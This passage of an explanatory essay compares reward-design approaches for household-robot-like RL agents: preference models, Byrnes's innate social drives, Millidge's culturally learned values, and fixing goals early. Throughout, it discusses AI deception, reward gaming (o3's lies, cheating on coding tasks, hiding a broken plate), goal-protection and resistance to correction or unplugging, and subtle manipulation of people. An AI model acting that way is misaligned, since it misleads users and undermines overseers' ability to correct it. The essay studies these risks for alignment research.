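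Turner concedes that training on many different tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward may be all that the tasks have in common. In a toy mathematical model from *Physics of RL* (2026), reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. If real agents behave this way, a general household robot would be more likely to seek reward than an agent that only plays Pong.

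### Evidence from language models and people

Some readers of Byrnes's critique of Silver and Sutton suspect that companies will have to solve reward gaming before they can build extremely capable systems, because an agent that fakes its results isn't useful. The tools would then exist before the worst danger did. Byrnes agrees that companies will fix gaming they can see. He considers the lies of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 too obvious to be an example of what worries him. Customers complain when they notice a model cheating, but their complaints put no pressure on companies to fix cheating that stays hidden.

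In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes expects that, without new techniques, superintelligent AI will lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it. He imagines an optimist objecting that neither language models nor most people are like that.

Byrnes's explanation is that language models get most of their abilities and habits from imitating human text. Training on human feedback then changes them only slightly, because developers limit the change. Without that limit, he says, a model might produce strange but harmless nonsense that scores well. A brain-like agent would get all its abilities from reinforcement learning, so a similar limit would leave it unable to do much.

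Byrnes notes that models later trained on tasks that software can check, such as coding problems, have often lied and cheated, which fits his view better. One reader of the 2026 post objected that reinforcement learning now makes up a growing share of language-model training, so Byrnes should be less sure that the models' abilities come mainly from imitation. If the reader is right, current language models are better evidence about brain-like agents than Byrnes allows, both when they cheat and when they remain helpful.

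People are a harder case for Byrnes, because he thinks the human brain is itself a reinforcement learner. Most people keep some promises even when nobody would find out if they broke them. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he says respond to what a person is thinking as well as what they do.

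## The case for innate drives like those of the brain

Byrnes thinks researchers could study human social drives to learn how to build agents that behave well when nobody is watching. The drive signal would differ from a preference model because programmers would write crude starting points for the reward, as evolution did for the brain, and the agent would learn the rest from experience without anyone rating its behavior.

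### Thirst, hunger and specialized cells

The evidence for innate drives is strongest for the body's needs. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents caused thirst, itch, nausea or an urgent need for air. One experiment from 2015 found that some groups of neurons drive thirst and others suppress it. Similarly, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus is active when an animal is hungry and another when it is full, and each inhibits the other.

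Such a drive depends on the state of the body, so food is much more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. The Atari reward models had no equivalent, because a given model always gave the same frames the same score. The stimulation experiments show that these cells can create a need, but not how the brain turns that need into a reward that a critic can learn from. That question is part of the dispute about dopamine.

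Chen and Macosko also point to recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into thousands of types by the genes active in each cell. The cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but they repeat largely the same types with small variations. The greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Chen and Macosko think this is because a general learning algorithm can grow by copying one module many times, while every innate behavior needs its own circuit. Even swallowing requires a circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles in the head and keeps track of breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway.

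This fits the division into learning and steering subsystems, but a variety of cell types doesn't show that a region issues rewards, because the cells can control reflexes such as swallowing instead. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea, so their paper applies his framework to new data and isn't an independent argument for it.

There is some direct evidence about social drives. In Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, who works on both neuroscience and AI, describes two findings in mice. Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard identified circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. David Anderson's lab at Caltech found other neurons in the same region that help control mating. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame or extreme generosity.

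Marblestone's best example of a reward that depends on learned information comes from songbirds. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came closer to or further from the remembered song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The young bird's brain computes the reward from its own memory, so no other bird has to judge the practice.

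### The spider behind the bookcase

Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why a reward might need learned information. A brainstem circuit can detect a spider's shape and movement, but it can't detect a spider that has crawled behind a bookcase. The hidden spider is still dangerous, and most people stay uneasy until they know it is gone.

Suppose the brain learned only in the critic, downstream of the reward. Seeing a spider brings a reward of −10. A spider hidden behind the bookcase involves many of the same concepts, so the critic might at first value that situation at −8. But no penalty arrives while the spider is out of sight. If each uneventful encounter halves the estimate, it goes to −4, then −2, then −1, and the person learns to avoid the penalty by closing their eyes.

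*Reward Function Design* describes an alternative that Byrnes calls generalization upstream of the reward signals. The brain has another learned component, a short-term predictor, which learns to predict from the person's current thoughts when the spider detector will fire. Its output can then trigger the same reaction as the detector. The thought "there is a spider behind the bookcase" therefore brings a real reward of −8, so the critic's estimate of −8 is correct and does not change.

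The predictor could lose its fear in the same way as the critic, because the detector stays silent whenever the spider is hidden. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain turns off the predictor's learning at those times. He explains this in words and diagrams, but the usual notation for supervised learning makes it easy to state:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,m\,(y-\hat y)\,\nabla_w\hat y$$

Here $w$ are the predictor's weights, $\hat y$ is its prediction, $y$ is the detector's output and $\eta$ is the size of each correction. The switch $m$ is 1 when the person is paying attention to what they see and 0 when they are remembering or imagining. When $m$ is 0, the predictor still produces an output, but its weights don't change.

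Attention also helps the predictor learn about the right thing. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, the predictor might learn to associate the fear with Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests the detector prevents this by forcing the person's attention onto the spider before the predictor learns.

### From faces to sympathy

Byrnes thinks that sympathy works on the same principle. He sets out the details in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he first published in 2024. The proposed process goes like this:

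1. Innate circuits detect simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person".
2. A short-term predictor learns which thoughts go with that signal, so that thinking about an absent friend can switch it on too.
3. When the signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Its model of feelings settles on whatever fits the other person. If a colleague called Zoe looks miserable, the model represents misery.
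4. Another predictor, which has learned from the person's own pleasure and displeasure, responds to that model. Because the "person" signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the response as information about Zoe.
5. The steering subsystem converts Zoe's apparent pleasure or displeasure into a reward. The size and sign depend on how much seems to be at stake and whether Zoe counts as a friend or an enemy.

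A rough formula for the last step is

$$r_{\text{social}}=g\,a\,f\,p$$

where $g$ is 1 if the "person" signal is on and 0 if it is off, $a$ is arousal, meaning how important the encounter feels, $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and $p$ is the other person's apparent pleasure. Suppose someone's neighbor and boss both seem pleased, with $p$ at 0.5, and both count as friends, with $f$ at 0.8. If arousal is 1 with the neighbor and 3 with the boss, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.2. For a rival with $f$ at −0.8, the sign flips and seeing the rival pleased is unpleasant. One circuit would therefore produce both compassion and spite.

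The predictor for people updates only when the senses detect a person. If it kept learning while a friend was away, it would be trained on thoughts of the friend paired with no face or voice, and it would gradually stop responding to those thoughts. Sympathy for absent people would then fade, and a person would learn that cheating a friend is fine as long as the friend isn't in the room.

Byrnes illustrates the result with an extreme case. An all-powerful being offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it destroy a planet of peaceful aliens, and nobody will ever know. Byrnes says he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself a punishment. The aliens have no human faces or voices to set off the innate detectors, but the predictor responds to the idea of them anyway. If a household robot had a drive like this, the thought of waking the baby would bring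 a penalty even when the parents were out.

The hypothesis becomes less certain at each step. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and short-term predictors and fairly confident about the role of attention, but he calls the specific social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where the "person" and friend-or-enemy signals are in the brain. In experiments, rats free trapped companions, but only those they are friendly with. Byrnes acknowledges that this could have a simpler explanation, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding. Marblestone is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details" and expects testing it to require years of large brain-mapping projects.

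### Approval as a reward

The proposed circuit responds strongly when someone makes eye contact or starts a conversation. At those moments, the other person is usually thinking about whoever they are looking at. So people learn to want others to feel good about them, as well as to feel good in general. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls the reward for others feeling good about us "approval reward" and the reward for others feeling good in general "sympathy reward".

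In Byrnes's account, approval reward is the closest thing to human feedback. A rater scores only the behavior they saw, but approval reward comes from a person's own sense of how others feel about them, and it can arise when they merely imagine a reaction. Someone cleaning an empty house might picture a friend admiring it and feel a little proud. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes suggests that such rewards occur thousands of times a day.

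Byrnes expects that if a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever they saw it following the rules, the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them. A person with approval reward, by contrast, can be proud of following a rule when alone.

Pride could also help with long plans. An 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor has never been one, and a reward 15 years away can hardly explain why they go to chemistry class today. Byrnes thinks they go because it already feels good to be someone working toward a medical career. Similarly, someone saving for a car is proud of saving and may tell friends about it. An agent with something like pride could carry out some long plans for immediate rewards, without needing a discount factor extremely close to 1.

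A robot with approval reward might also be easier to correct than one that simply wants clean floors. People are often happy to change their values, which Byrnes attributes to approval reward, because friends tend to admire someone who is open to persuasion. He quotes Paul Christiano's observation that normal people who found their help unwelcome would try to help in a different way. A robot with this attitude would stop vacuuming at night if the family disliked it, rather than look for a way to vacuum unnoticed.

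But people who want approval also claim credit they haven't earned, avoid blame and compete for status. They care more about the opinions of people who seem important to them, so a robot could end up caring a lot about the father's opinion and very little about the toddler's. Byrnes also stresses that a reinforcement learning agent would have no approval reward unless programmers wrote it in, and that nobody knows how to do this. Even a correct copy of the human circuit might produce different results in a machine that doesn't grow up with a human body in a human society.

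The table compares a preference model with the drives that Byrnes describes.

| | Preference model | Innate drives |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reward | Raters, through their choices | Evolution in animals, programmers in an AI |
| When it updates | When people supply new answers | The built-in part hardly changes, and the predictors learn when the detectors have something to detect |
| What it can see | Recorded behavior and its visible results | The state of the body, simple sensory cues and, through the predictors, the agent's thoughts |
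| How it fails | It rewards behavior that only looks good | It responds to the wrong things, misses the right ones, or encourages the agent to avoid unpleasant thoughts |
| How far designers can adjust it | They can collect more comparisons at any time | They can edit the code, but nobody knows what code would produce compassion |

### How sympathy fails

For much of history, people who presumably had these drives accepted slavery. Byrnes himself gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of how sympathy fails. He lists five ways this can happen: someone may fail to think about the sufferer, fail to see them as a person, see them as an enemy, consider them unimportant, or believe they are doing fine.

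Sympathy can even encourage these failures. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so people can feel better by helping, by looking away, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer deserves it. A robot with a drive like this could reduce its penalty by turning its camera away from a crying toddler. A reward that responds to thoughts can discourage secret harm, but it also gives the agent a reason to control what it thinks about.

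Byrnes explains partly through other drives why people don't always look away. People want others to see them as compassionate, and anxiety can force their attention back to the problem. The desire for approval also restrains sympathy when it goes too far. Sympathy alone might lead someone to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, but most people know that others would be horrified. If human decency depends on a balance like this, engineers who copied only one drive might get much worse behavior than they expected. Sympathy can also respond to things that don't need it, such as teddy bears.

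An innate drive can become outdated too. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. Chen and Macosko report that, because of climate change, day length and temperature no longer match as they did, but the caribou still migrate by day length. Human drives for calorie-rich food and social approval now respond to processed sugar and social media. Some innate drives do change during life, for instance at puberty, but those changes are also products of evolution. A family that disliked a robot's innate drive would need a programmer to change it, whereas new comparisons could change a preference model.

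Slavery shows that human-like drives can leave people indifferent to terrible suffering, especially when their society approves of it. A very capable AI with the same weakness could do more harm than any individual person. None of this shows that a robot with these drives would be worse than one without them.

### Values learned from culture

Some societies have approved of slavery and others have condemned it, which also suggests that innate drives leave a lot undecided. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that human values are mostly concepts that people learn from language and culture, and that these are only loosely connected to innate drives.

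Millidge notes that innate rewards are strongest for basic needs such as food and water. Once people have satisfied those needs, innate rewards become infrequent and give little guidance. People then tend to ask what they should do, and their culture has already taught them what "should" means. The brain can plan around that concept roughly as a language model writes text to fit a prompt.

Learned concepts can also affect the reward itself. The brain regions that release dopamine receive signals from the cortex, which helps to explain why a photograph of a snake is less frightening than a real one. In Millidge's account, the same connections let people learn to find honesty rewarding. They hear the word together with other words for good things, and others praise them for being honest. Over time, the brain learns to reward actions that fit the concept.

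This account explains why people's values often contradict one another and can change after a conversation or a book. Millidge concludes that engineers don't need to copy the circuits of the brainstem. An AI that learns from human writing will acquire concepts such as honesty and kindness, and Millidge thinks GPT-4 already understood them in considerable detail in 2023. The harder problem is making reinforcement learning attach the agent's motivation to those concepts. Millidge is least certain about this step, and says the result would also have to withstand an agent searching for ways to score well on its own values.

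If Millidge is right, preference models look more promising. The family's comparisons would only have to pick out the concept of kindness that the robot's world model already contained and connect it to the reward. Millidge says that training language models on human feedback already does this to some extent, but that nobody knows how well.

Millidge calls the theory highly speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. The theory may also need at least one of the drives that Byrnes describes, because praise can teach a child to value honesty only if the child finds praise rewarding. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history and so helped to pass on norms. Culture could therefore determine what people approve of, while an innate drive makes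 them care about approval. On this view, approval reward would have helped to maintain slavery wherever most people accepted it.

Values learned from culture are also easier to manipulate. Millidge points out that people can come to like an idea if they repeatedly hear it alongside things they already like, and that most propaganda works this way. A robot that kept learning its values from conversation and television for thirty years would have the same weakness.

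### LeCun's built-in costs

LeCun's architecture, with its hard-wired intrinsic cost, is closer to Byrnes's view than to Millidge's. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes LeCun's examples of drives that engineers could build in. A robot might have a lower cost when it is standing up, has a full energy supply or experiences something new. It might also have a lower cost when it interacts with people or perceives joy in people nearby, which LeCun intends as a basis for empathy.

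The cost module can score both the current situation and situations that the world model predicts. The robot could therefore reject a plan that it predicts would upset a child. Leike and colleagues proposed using a preference model in the same way.

Fortune (2025) reported in August that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, had proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would treat people as if they were its babies. LeCun called this a simplified version of what he himself had long advocated. According to The Decoder, LeCun's built-in objectives would include empathy and submission to humans, along with many simpler rules, such as that a robot shouldn't swing its arm when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife.

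These objectives differ in how hard they are to build. A programmer can measure battery charge directly and could write a reasonable version of the knife rule with a detector for people and one for knives. Joy is much harder to measure. If the robot counted smiles, it might show the children cartoons all day. A detector for real joy would have to be trained on examples that someone provides. The "hard-wired" drive would then contain a learned model of human judgments, so it would face some of the same problems as a preference model.

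### Preferences as one drive among several

Engineers could also combine innate drives with a learned reward model. Chen and Macosko contrast the brain, where many opposing drives keep one another in check, with language models, whose developers usually add a reward model of human preferences after most of the training. They suggest that AI may be hard to align partly because it lacks a set of objectives as detailed as the brain's. This is an analogy, not an experimental result, but it gives a reason to treat human preferences as one drive among several.

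In a simple hybrid, some rewards would depend on the robot's state, much as hunger depends on the body's. Suppose the reward model gives 4 points for folding the next load of laundry, while going to the charger earns $10(1-b)$ points, where $b$ is the fraction of charge left in the battery. At 90% charge, going to the charger earns 1 point, so the robot keeps folding. At 10%, it earns 9 points, so the robot goes to charge. The family doesn't have to compare any clips to teach the robot when to charge.

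The drawback is that the robot now has a goal of its own. If it plans ahead, it may object when the family wants to unplug it for a month. Each additional drive can conflict with what people want, so opposing drives make an agent safer only if they restrain unwanted behavior.

A more ambitious hybrid would use people's comparisons to train a social drive like those Byrnes describes. The reward models of 2017 already had something in common with his short-term predictors, in that they learned from people, generalized to behavior nobody had rated, and changed only when new answers arrived. If a robot with such a model left a mess while nobody was home, the lack of complaints wouldn't train the model to rate messes as acceptable.

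The main difference is that the Atari models received only the screen and the agent's actions, whereas Byrnes's predictors respond to thoughts. Engineers could record the activity of the robot's world model along with each clip and give both to the reward model. If the parents kept rejecting clips in which the robot expected to wake the baby, the reward model could learn to penalize that expectation. The robot would then get a low reward for a plan to vacuum outside the nursery, even if no camera showed the baby.

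This would work only if the parents knew what they were judging. If the robot hid a broken plate and the parents preferred the clip of the tidy kitchen, the reward model might learn to reward thoughts about hiding things. A partial remedy could borrow Byrnes's rule for the person predictor, which the brain supposedly trains only when it has direct evidence of a person. Engineers could likewise train the reward model only on episodes that someone had checked thoroughly, including what happened off camera. The family would have fewer usable clips, but they would be less likely to teach the robot to hide things.

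Even then, the robot might learn to represent the sleeping baby in ways that the reward model didn't detect, much as people avoid thinking about suffering. Training also became unstable when Ibarz and colleagues let a reward model share part of an Atari agent's network. Recording the world model's activity without sharing any weights might avoid that instability, but the reward model would still depend on internal representations that change as the robot learns.

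## The case for forming goals from feedback and then limiting further change

A reward model that takes the robot's thoughts as input would have to stay accurate as those thoughts changed over thirty years. Some researchers would rather collect feedback only while the robot is still easy to correct, and then stop most further change to its goals. On this view, a preference model could be useful for forming the robot's goals even if it would make a poor lifelong drive signal.

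### Learning facts and learning wishes

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning algorithms that run throughout a person's life. One learns how the world works and finds plans. For example, someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala learns a fact, but their desires stay the same. The other uses reward to update what the person wants. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again, and someone who becomes depressed may stop wanting things they used to enjoy.

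In the household robot, the first algorithm trains the world model and the second trains the critic. Byrnes thinks designers can't switch off the first, because an agent has to keep learning about the world to get anything important done. But they could slow or stop the second. After each experience, the critic corrects its estimate by

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the prediction error and $\alpha$, the learning rate, is the share of the error that the critic corrects at once. If $\alpha$ is zero, the robot's wishes no longer change, though new facts can still change what it does. A robot that learns that the new dishwasher leaks will stop running it overnight, because it already wanted dry floors.

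Suppose a year of close supervision has taught the critic to value a shortcut through the nursery at −8. The parents then go back to work, and the robot earns a reward of 2 each time it takes the shortcut unnoticed. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first of these rewards raises the estimate to −7, and the sixteenth makes it positive. If $\alpha$ is zero, the estimate stays at −8. But if the critic attached the penalty to the room instead of the sleeping baby, the robot will still avoid the room ten years later, when it has become a study.

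Byrnes connects this distinction to outer and inner misalignment. Continued updates worsen specification gaming, such as hiding toys behind the sofa to earn reward. Missing updates cause goal misgeneralization, such as still vacuuming in the morning after a new baby has arrived.

Stopping all updates to the critic might make the robot less capable, since it would no longer form useful habits. Byrnes thinks this loss is manageable. A planner can work out the steps toward a goal without first learning to value each step, and designers could let habits form but keep them too weak to outweigh the main goal.

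Limiting changes to an agent's desires differs from the limit that developers put on language models, which applies to behavior. A desire can exist for years without showing in behavior. For example, Byrnes wants to visit Paris but has never been. An agent with fixed desires could still come up with plans that nobody had seen before.

### Three ways to fix a goal

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed one method in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal activity represents. Wentworth assumes that a capable AI will contain both a concept of what people want from it and a general search process that can look for ways to reach any goal. Engineers would find both and set the concept as the search's goal. They would probably have to do this repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming, so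 that the AI didn't acquire a bad goal first.

Setting the goal directly would solve the inner alignment problem, but engineers would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express in the AI's own concepts than "human values". He does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

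Critics in the comments doubted that AIs will contain a search process that engineers can redirect. The chess program Stockfish, for example, combines search with specialized rules of thumb for winning, most of which would be useless if someone told it to collect as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance helps with any destination. He also pointed out that people take on new tasks all the time, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice.

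A small reinforcement learning agent in a toy world provides a little evidence on this. *Searching for Goals* reports that researchers could partly redirect the agent's reflexes to other goals, but that it had no long-range reasoning they could redirect. So Wentworth's assumption failed for that agent, though it might hold for a more capable one.

A brain-like agent would avoid part of this difficulty, because programmers would write a planner and a critic into its source code and know where its desires were. In 2023, Byrnes proposed a version for such agents, which he called a plan for "mediocre alignment". Engineers would wait until the agent had learned a concept such as human flourishing, record which internal activity represents it, and edit the critic to value that concept very highly. They would have to do this before the agent was able and willing to resist.

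In Byrnes's simplified picture, the value of a plan is a weighted sum over the concepts it involves:

$$V(\text{plan})=\sum_i w_i\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is how strongly the plan involves concept $i$, and $w_i$ is the value the critic gives that concept. Suppose the robot has a fixed weight of 50 on the family's flourishing and a learned weight of 5 on a tidy kitchen. Letting the teenager cook scores 0.6 on flourishing and −0.8 on tidiness, for a weighted total of 26. If the robot cooks, the scores are 0.4 and 1, for a total of 25, so it leaves the cooking to the teenager. But if years of praise for clean counters raise the weight on tidiness to 10, the totals become 22 and 30, and the robot does the cooking itself.

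Byrnes's plan therefore either stops updating the critic or prevents any other desire from becoming comparably strong. The second option must keep other desires well below the main goal's strength, because in this example a desire with a fifth of the main goal's weight is enough to change the decision.

Seth Herd, who works with Byrnes, argued in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) that the plan was unusually specific and practical and that researchers had neglected it. In 2024, Herd grouped it with Wentworth's plan under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". The group also includes agents built on language models, whose developers can state the goal in words. In each case, the AI first learns about the world by any method that works, and people then choose its goal from what it has learned.

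Herd compares this to teaching an alien about kindness. A teacher could show it many examples of people helping one another, but it might learn something slightly different, such as charity. If the teacher could read the alien's mind, they could wait until it thought of kindness and then say "that!"

None of these proposals requires preference comparisons, but comparisons could help engineers find the right concept. The family could choose between clips, and engineers could look for a concept that is consistently more active in the robot when it watches the preferred ones. The answers would then only have to identify a concept the robot already has. Alternatively, the robot could spend its first year learning from an ordinary reward model, and then its designers would reduce $\alpha$. In both cases the robot would have much less time to find and exploit errors in the family's answers than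 if the reward model ran for thirty years.

Byrnes has pointed out that an AI that learns from clips of one person deceiving another may come to dislike deception by anybody. It might then try to control people to stop them from lying, when its designers only wanted it to be honest itself. Using clips of the robot's own behavior avoids this problem, but the family would give low ratings only to the lies they noticed.

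### Stopping too late or too early

Byrnes calls the process by which reward adjusts desires "sculpting", and too much or too little of it is dangerous. With too much, the critic fits the reward so closely that it also fits the reward's errors. Designers can at least try to predict the result by asking which strategies would earn the most reward.

If an agent's goals can change too little after they first form, they depend on what the agent happened to learn first, on details of its learning algorithm, and perhaps even on the random numbers it started with. Suppose one robot spends its first year with a newborn and learns to value quiet, while an identical robot spends it with three teenagers and learns to value speed. If their designers then stop updating the goals, the robots will keep different goals even if both later work for the same family.

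Byrnes considers this a minor problem. He worries more that the concepts behind a fixed goal will shift as the agent learns. A person in an unfamiliar situation can think it over and consult their social instincts again. An agent with a fixed goal and no such instincts might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* replied that language models such as Claude already reason carefully about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using what they learned from human text and later training. Byrnes thinks many of these cases are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The reader's point still suggests that an agent could use its knowledge of human morality to extend a goal to new situations, though it would also have to want to extend the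 goal as people would.

Early stopping, a standard technique, might seem to offer a middle way. Networks often learn the main pattern in their data first, so engineers stop training before the networks learn much of the noise. If an agent learned what its designers meant before it learned the loopholes in the reward, they could stop updating its critic at that point.

Byrnes doubts that an agent would learn in this order. He compares "don't mislead people" with "don't get caught misleading people". The second isn't obviously more complicated, since both require the agent to keep track of what someone else believes. He expects the agent to learn the second first, because it is directly connected to people's visible annoyance. If the household robot's designers stopped the updates after three months, they might make the robot's wish to avoid frowns permanent.

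Another reader objected that an agent is more likely to deceive people as a means to some other goal than because it values not getting caught. If so, early stopping wouldn't prevent deception, because the agent would keep learning how to plan.

Byrnes concludes that any useful limit has to be selective, such as a cap on rival desires. Human social drives are another example in his account, because they learn about people mainly when people are present.

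### An agent that protects its own goals

The agent, rather than its designers, may decide when the updates stop. An agent that understood how its own learning works could avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration".

An AI would also have more direct methods, because code is much easier to edit than a brain. It could lower its own learning rate, build a successor with different update rules, or give itself a way to inspect each change to its desires and undo the ones it disliked.

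The learner would have a reason to resist changes to its goals if it cared about the distant future. Byrnes imagines someone making steady progress on a years-long project to prevent nuclear war. If a friend offers them a drug that would make them content with the world as it is, they will refuse, because they want the project to succeed.

Whether this is good for the family depends on the robot's goal at the time. A robot whose goal was to help might protect that goal from careless ratings, but one whose goal had become spotless floors could protect that instead. It could resist correction just by consistently cleaning up every mess, because raters would have no clip of it leaving a mess alone to mark as better.

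Byrnes says that an agent will protect its goals from change as a very strong default, but not with certainty. It can have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek change, as people often do. A reader suggested that this exception may not apply to much smarter agents, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The reader also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, had tried and failed to design a stable motivation that doesn't give an agent the incentive to protect its goals.

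### Doubts about which goal to fix

Wentworth's and Byrnes's proposals both need a concept precise enough to serve as a goal. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) argues that an AI may well have concepts for the things people care about, but that these could be very fuzzy. Some researchers hope to find concepts with no fuzziness, but Byrnes says he knows of none that would stay precise in every future the AI could create, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and still be useful for protecting the world from other AIs.

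Herd's answer is to fix a goal such as "do what I mean, and check with me". People could then keep revising the robot's tasks without changing its goal. If the family asked it to be quiet after nine or to leave more mess in the kitchen, the robot would comply because its goal was to follow their intentions.

Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his plan. In 2023 he thought it might or might not lead to a good future. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he wrote that it seems to clash with continuous learning and that its motivation system would be unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. He had also come to see fixed goals and human-like innate drives as two points on a spectrum, and wrote, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks."

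Byrnes's next discussion of the problem, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), casts doubt on goals like Herd's. He considers helpfulness, obedience and corrigibility (willingness to let people correct or switch off the AI), all of which require the AI not to manipulate people into wanting something else. But Byrnes argues that people distinguish good advice from manipulation using an intuition about free will, which treats a person's choices as having no earlier cause. The better an AI could predict how its words would affect someone, the less sense the distinction would make to it.

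Human behavior gives some reason to worry. Byrnes observes that people who learn to influence others usually describe this as inspiration or leadership. A robot that wanted clean floors and also wanted to avoid manipulating anyone might gradually talk the family into higher standards of cleanliness while regarding this as helpful advice.

One possible fix is to penalize the AI for any effect on what people want, but that would discourage the robot from telling the parents that their teenager hasn't cooked for months, because the news might change what they want it to do. Another possible fix is to make the AI indifferent to what people end up believing, but Byrnes thinks such an AI would be bad at explaining anything difficult.

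A commenter argued that a sound concept of non-manipulation probably exists. The commenter reasoned that a general intelligence solves a large problem by working on smaller ones, and would fail if the part working on a small problem kept taking over the rest of the mind. Any capable AI must therefore have some way to prevent this, which engineers might be able to use. Byrnes replied that people manage without separate parts by keeping the larger goal in the back of their minds. The commenter pointed out that people often lose sight of that goal. Byrnes agreed, but said they later notice the failure, feel bad about it and learn to avoid it. That kind of learning changes what a person is drawn to do, so a robot whose critic had stopped learning completely could not learn this way.

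## Whether short clips can convey what matters in the long run

People's answers have to convey what they want from a robot, whether they correct it for thirty years or shape its goals only in the first year. In the 2017 experiments, raters watched clips one to two seconds long. But many of a family's most important wishes concern things that take months, such as a teenager learning to cook.

### What a second or two shows

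Christiano and colleagues chose their clip length by timing the raters. With very short clips, raters needed time just to work out what was going on, so cutting the clips further saved little time. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip in that range, which was 1.7 seconds in Atari.

On the simulated robots, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips, and would have taken far more comparisons to match the same results. With longer clips, the reward model learned more per comparison but less per frame, while the rater's work grew roughly in proportion to clip length. In Atari, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context, and in Qbert even 1.7-second clips could confuse raters.

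These findings are about the most efficient way to teach tasks whose rewards mostly arrive within seconds, so they provide little evidence about rewards that arrive long after the clip ends. For example, Atari raters were told to treat a clip that began just after the agent had died as average play, whatever mistake had caused the death. Similarly, a household robot might leave a pan on the stove in one clip and stand in a burning kitchen in another, with nothing to show raters that the first led to the second.

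### Three theories of what raters compare

The standard method assumes that a rater adds up the rewards within each clip and ignores everything afterwards. Researchers call this sum the partial return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

Two rival theories keep the rest of the method and change only this score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible play, which they call regret:

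$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the future reward that the best policy would collect from situation $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the future reward it would collect if it had to take action $a_t$ first. A clip in which every action is optimal has zero regret, and raters prefer the clip with less regret.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that raters add up the rewards in the clip and then add what they expect to follow. This is the bootstrapped return:

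$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The last term is the rater's own estimate of the future from the point where the clip ends, and it can be wrong.

Suppose a pan starts to smoke while the robot is wiping the counter. In one clip the robot keeps wiping, which earns a reward of 1 but leads to a future worth −30. In the other it turns off the stove, which earns a reward of 0 but leads to a future worth 10. The best possible behavior from the start is also worth 10.

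| Score | Keeps wiping | Turns off the stove | Clip the rater should prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 1 | 0 | Keeps wiping |
| Regret (lower is better) | 39 | 0 | Turns off the stove |
| Bootstrapped return | −29 | 10 | Turns off the stove |

Any parent would choose the second clip, so partial return is a poor theory of this choice.

Regret and bootstrapped return can also disagree, because regret adjusts for where a clip starts. A robot that makes a small mistake in a tidy house may have a better future than one that does everything right in a flooded house. The first robot then has the higher bootstrapped return, even though the second has the lower regret. The two measures can also differ because of luck. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, bootstrapped return includes the winnings, but regret still counts the purchase as a mistake.

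Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on people who had learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

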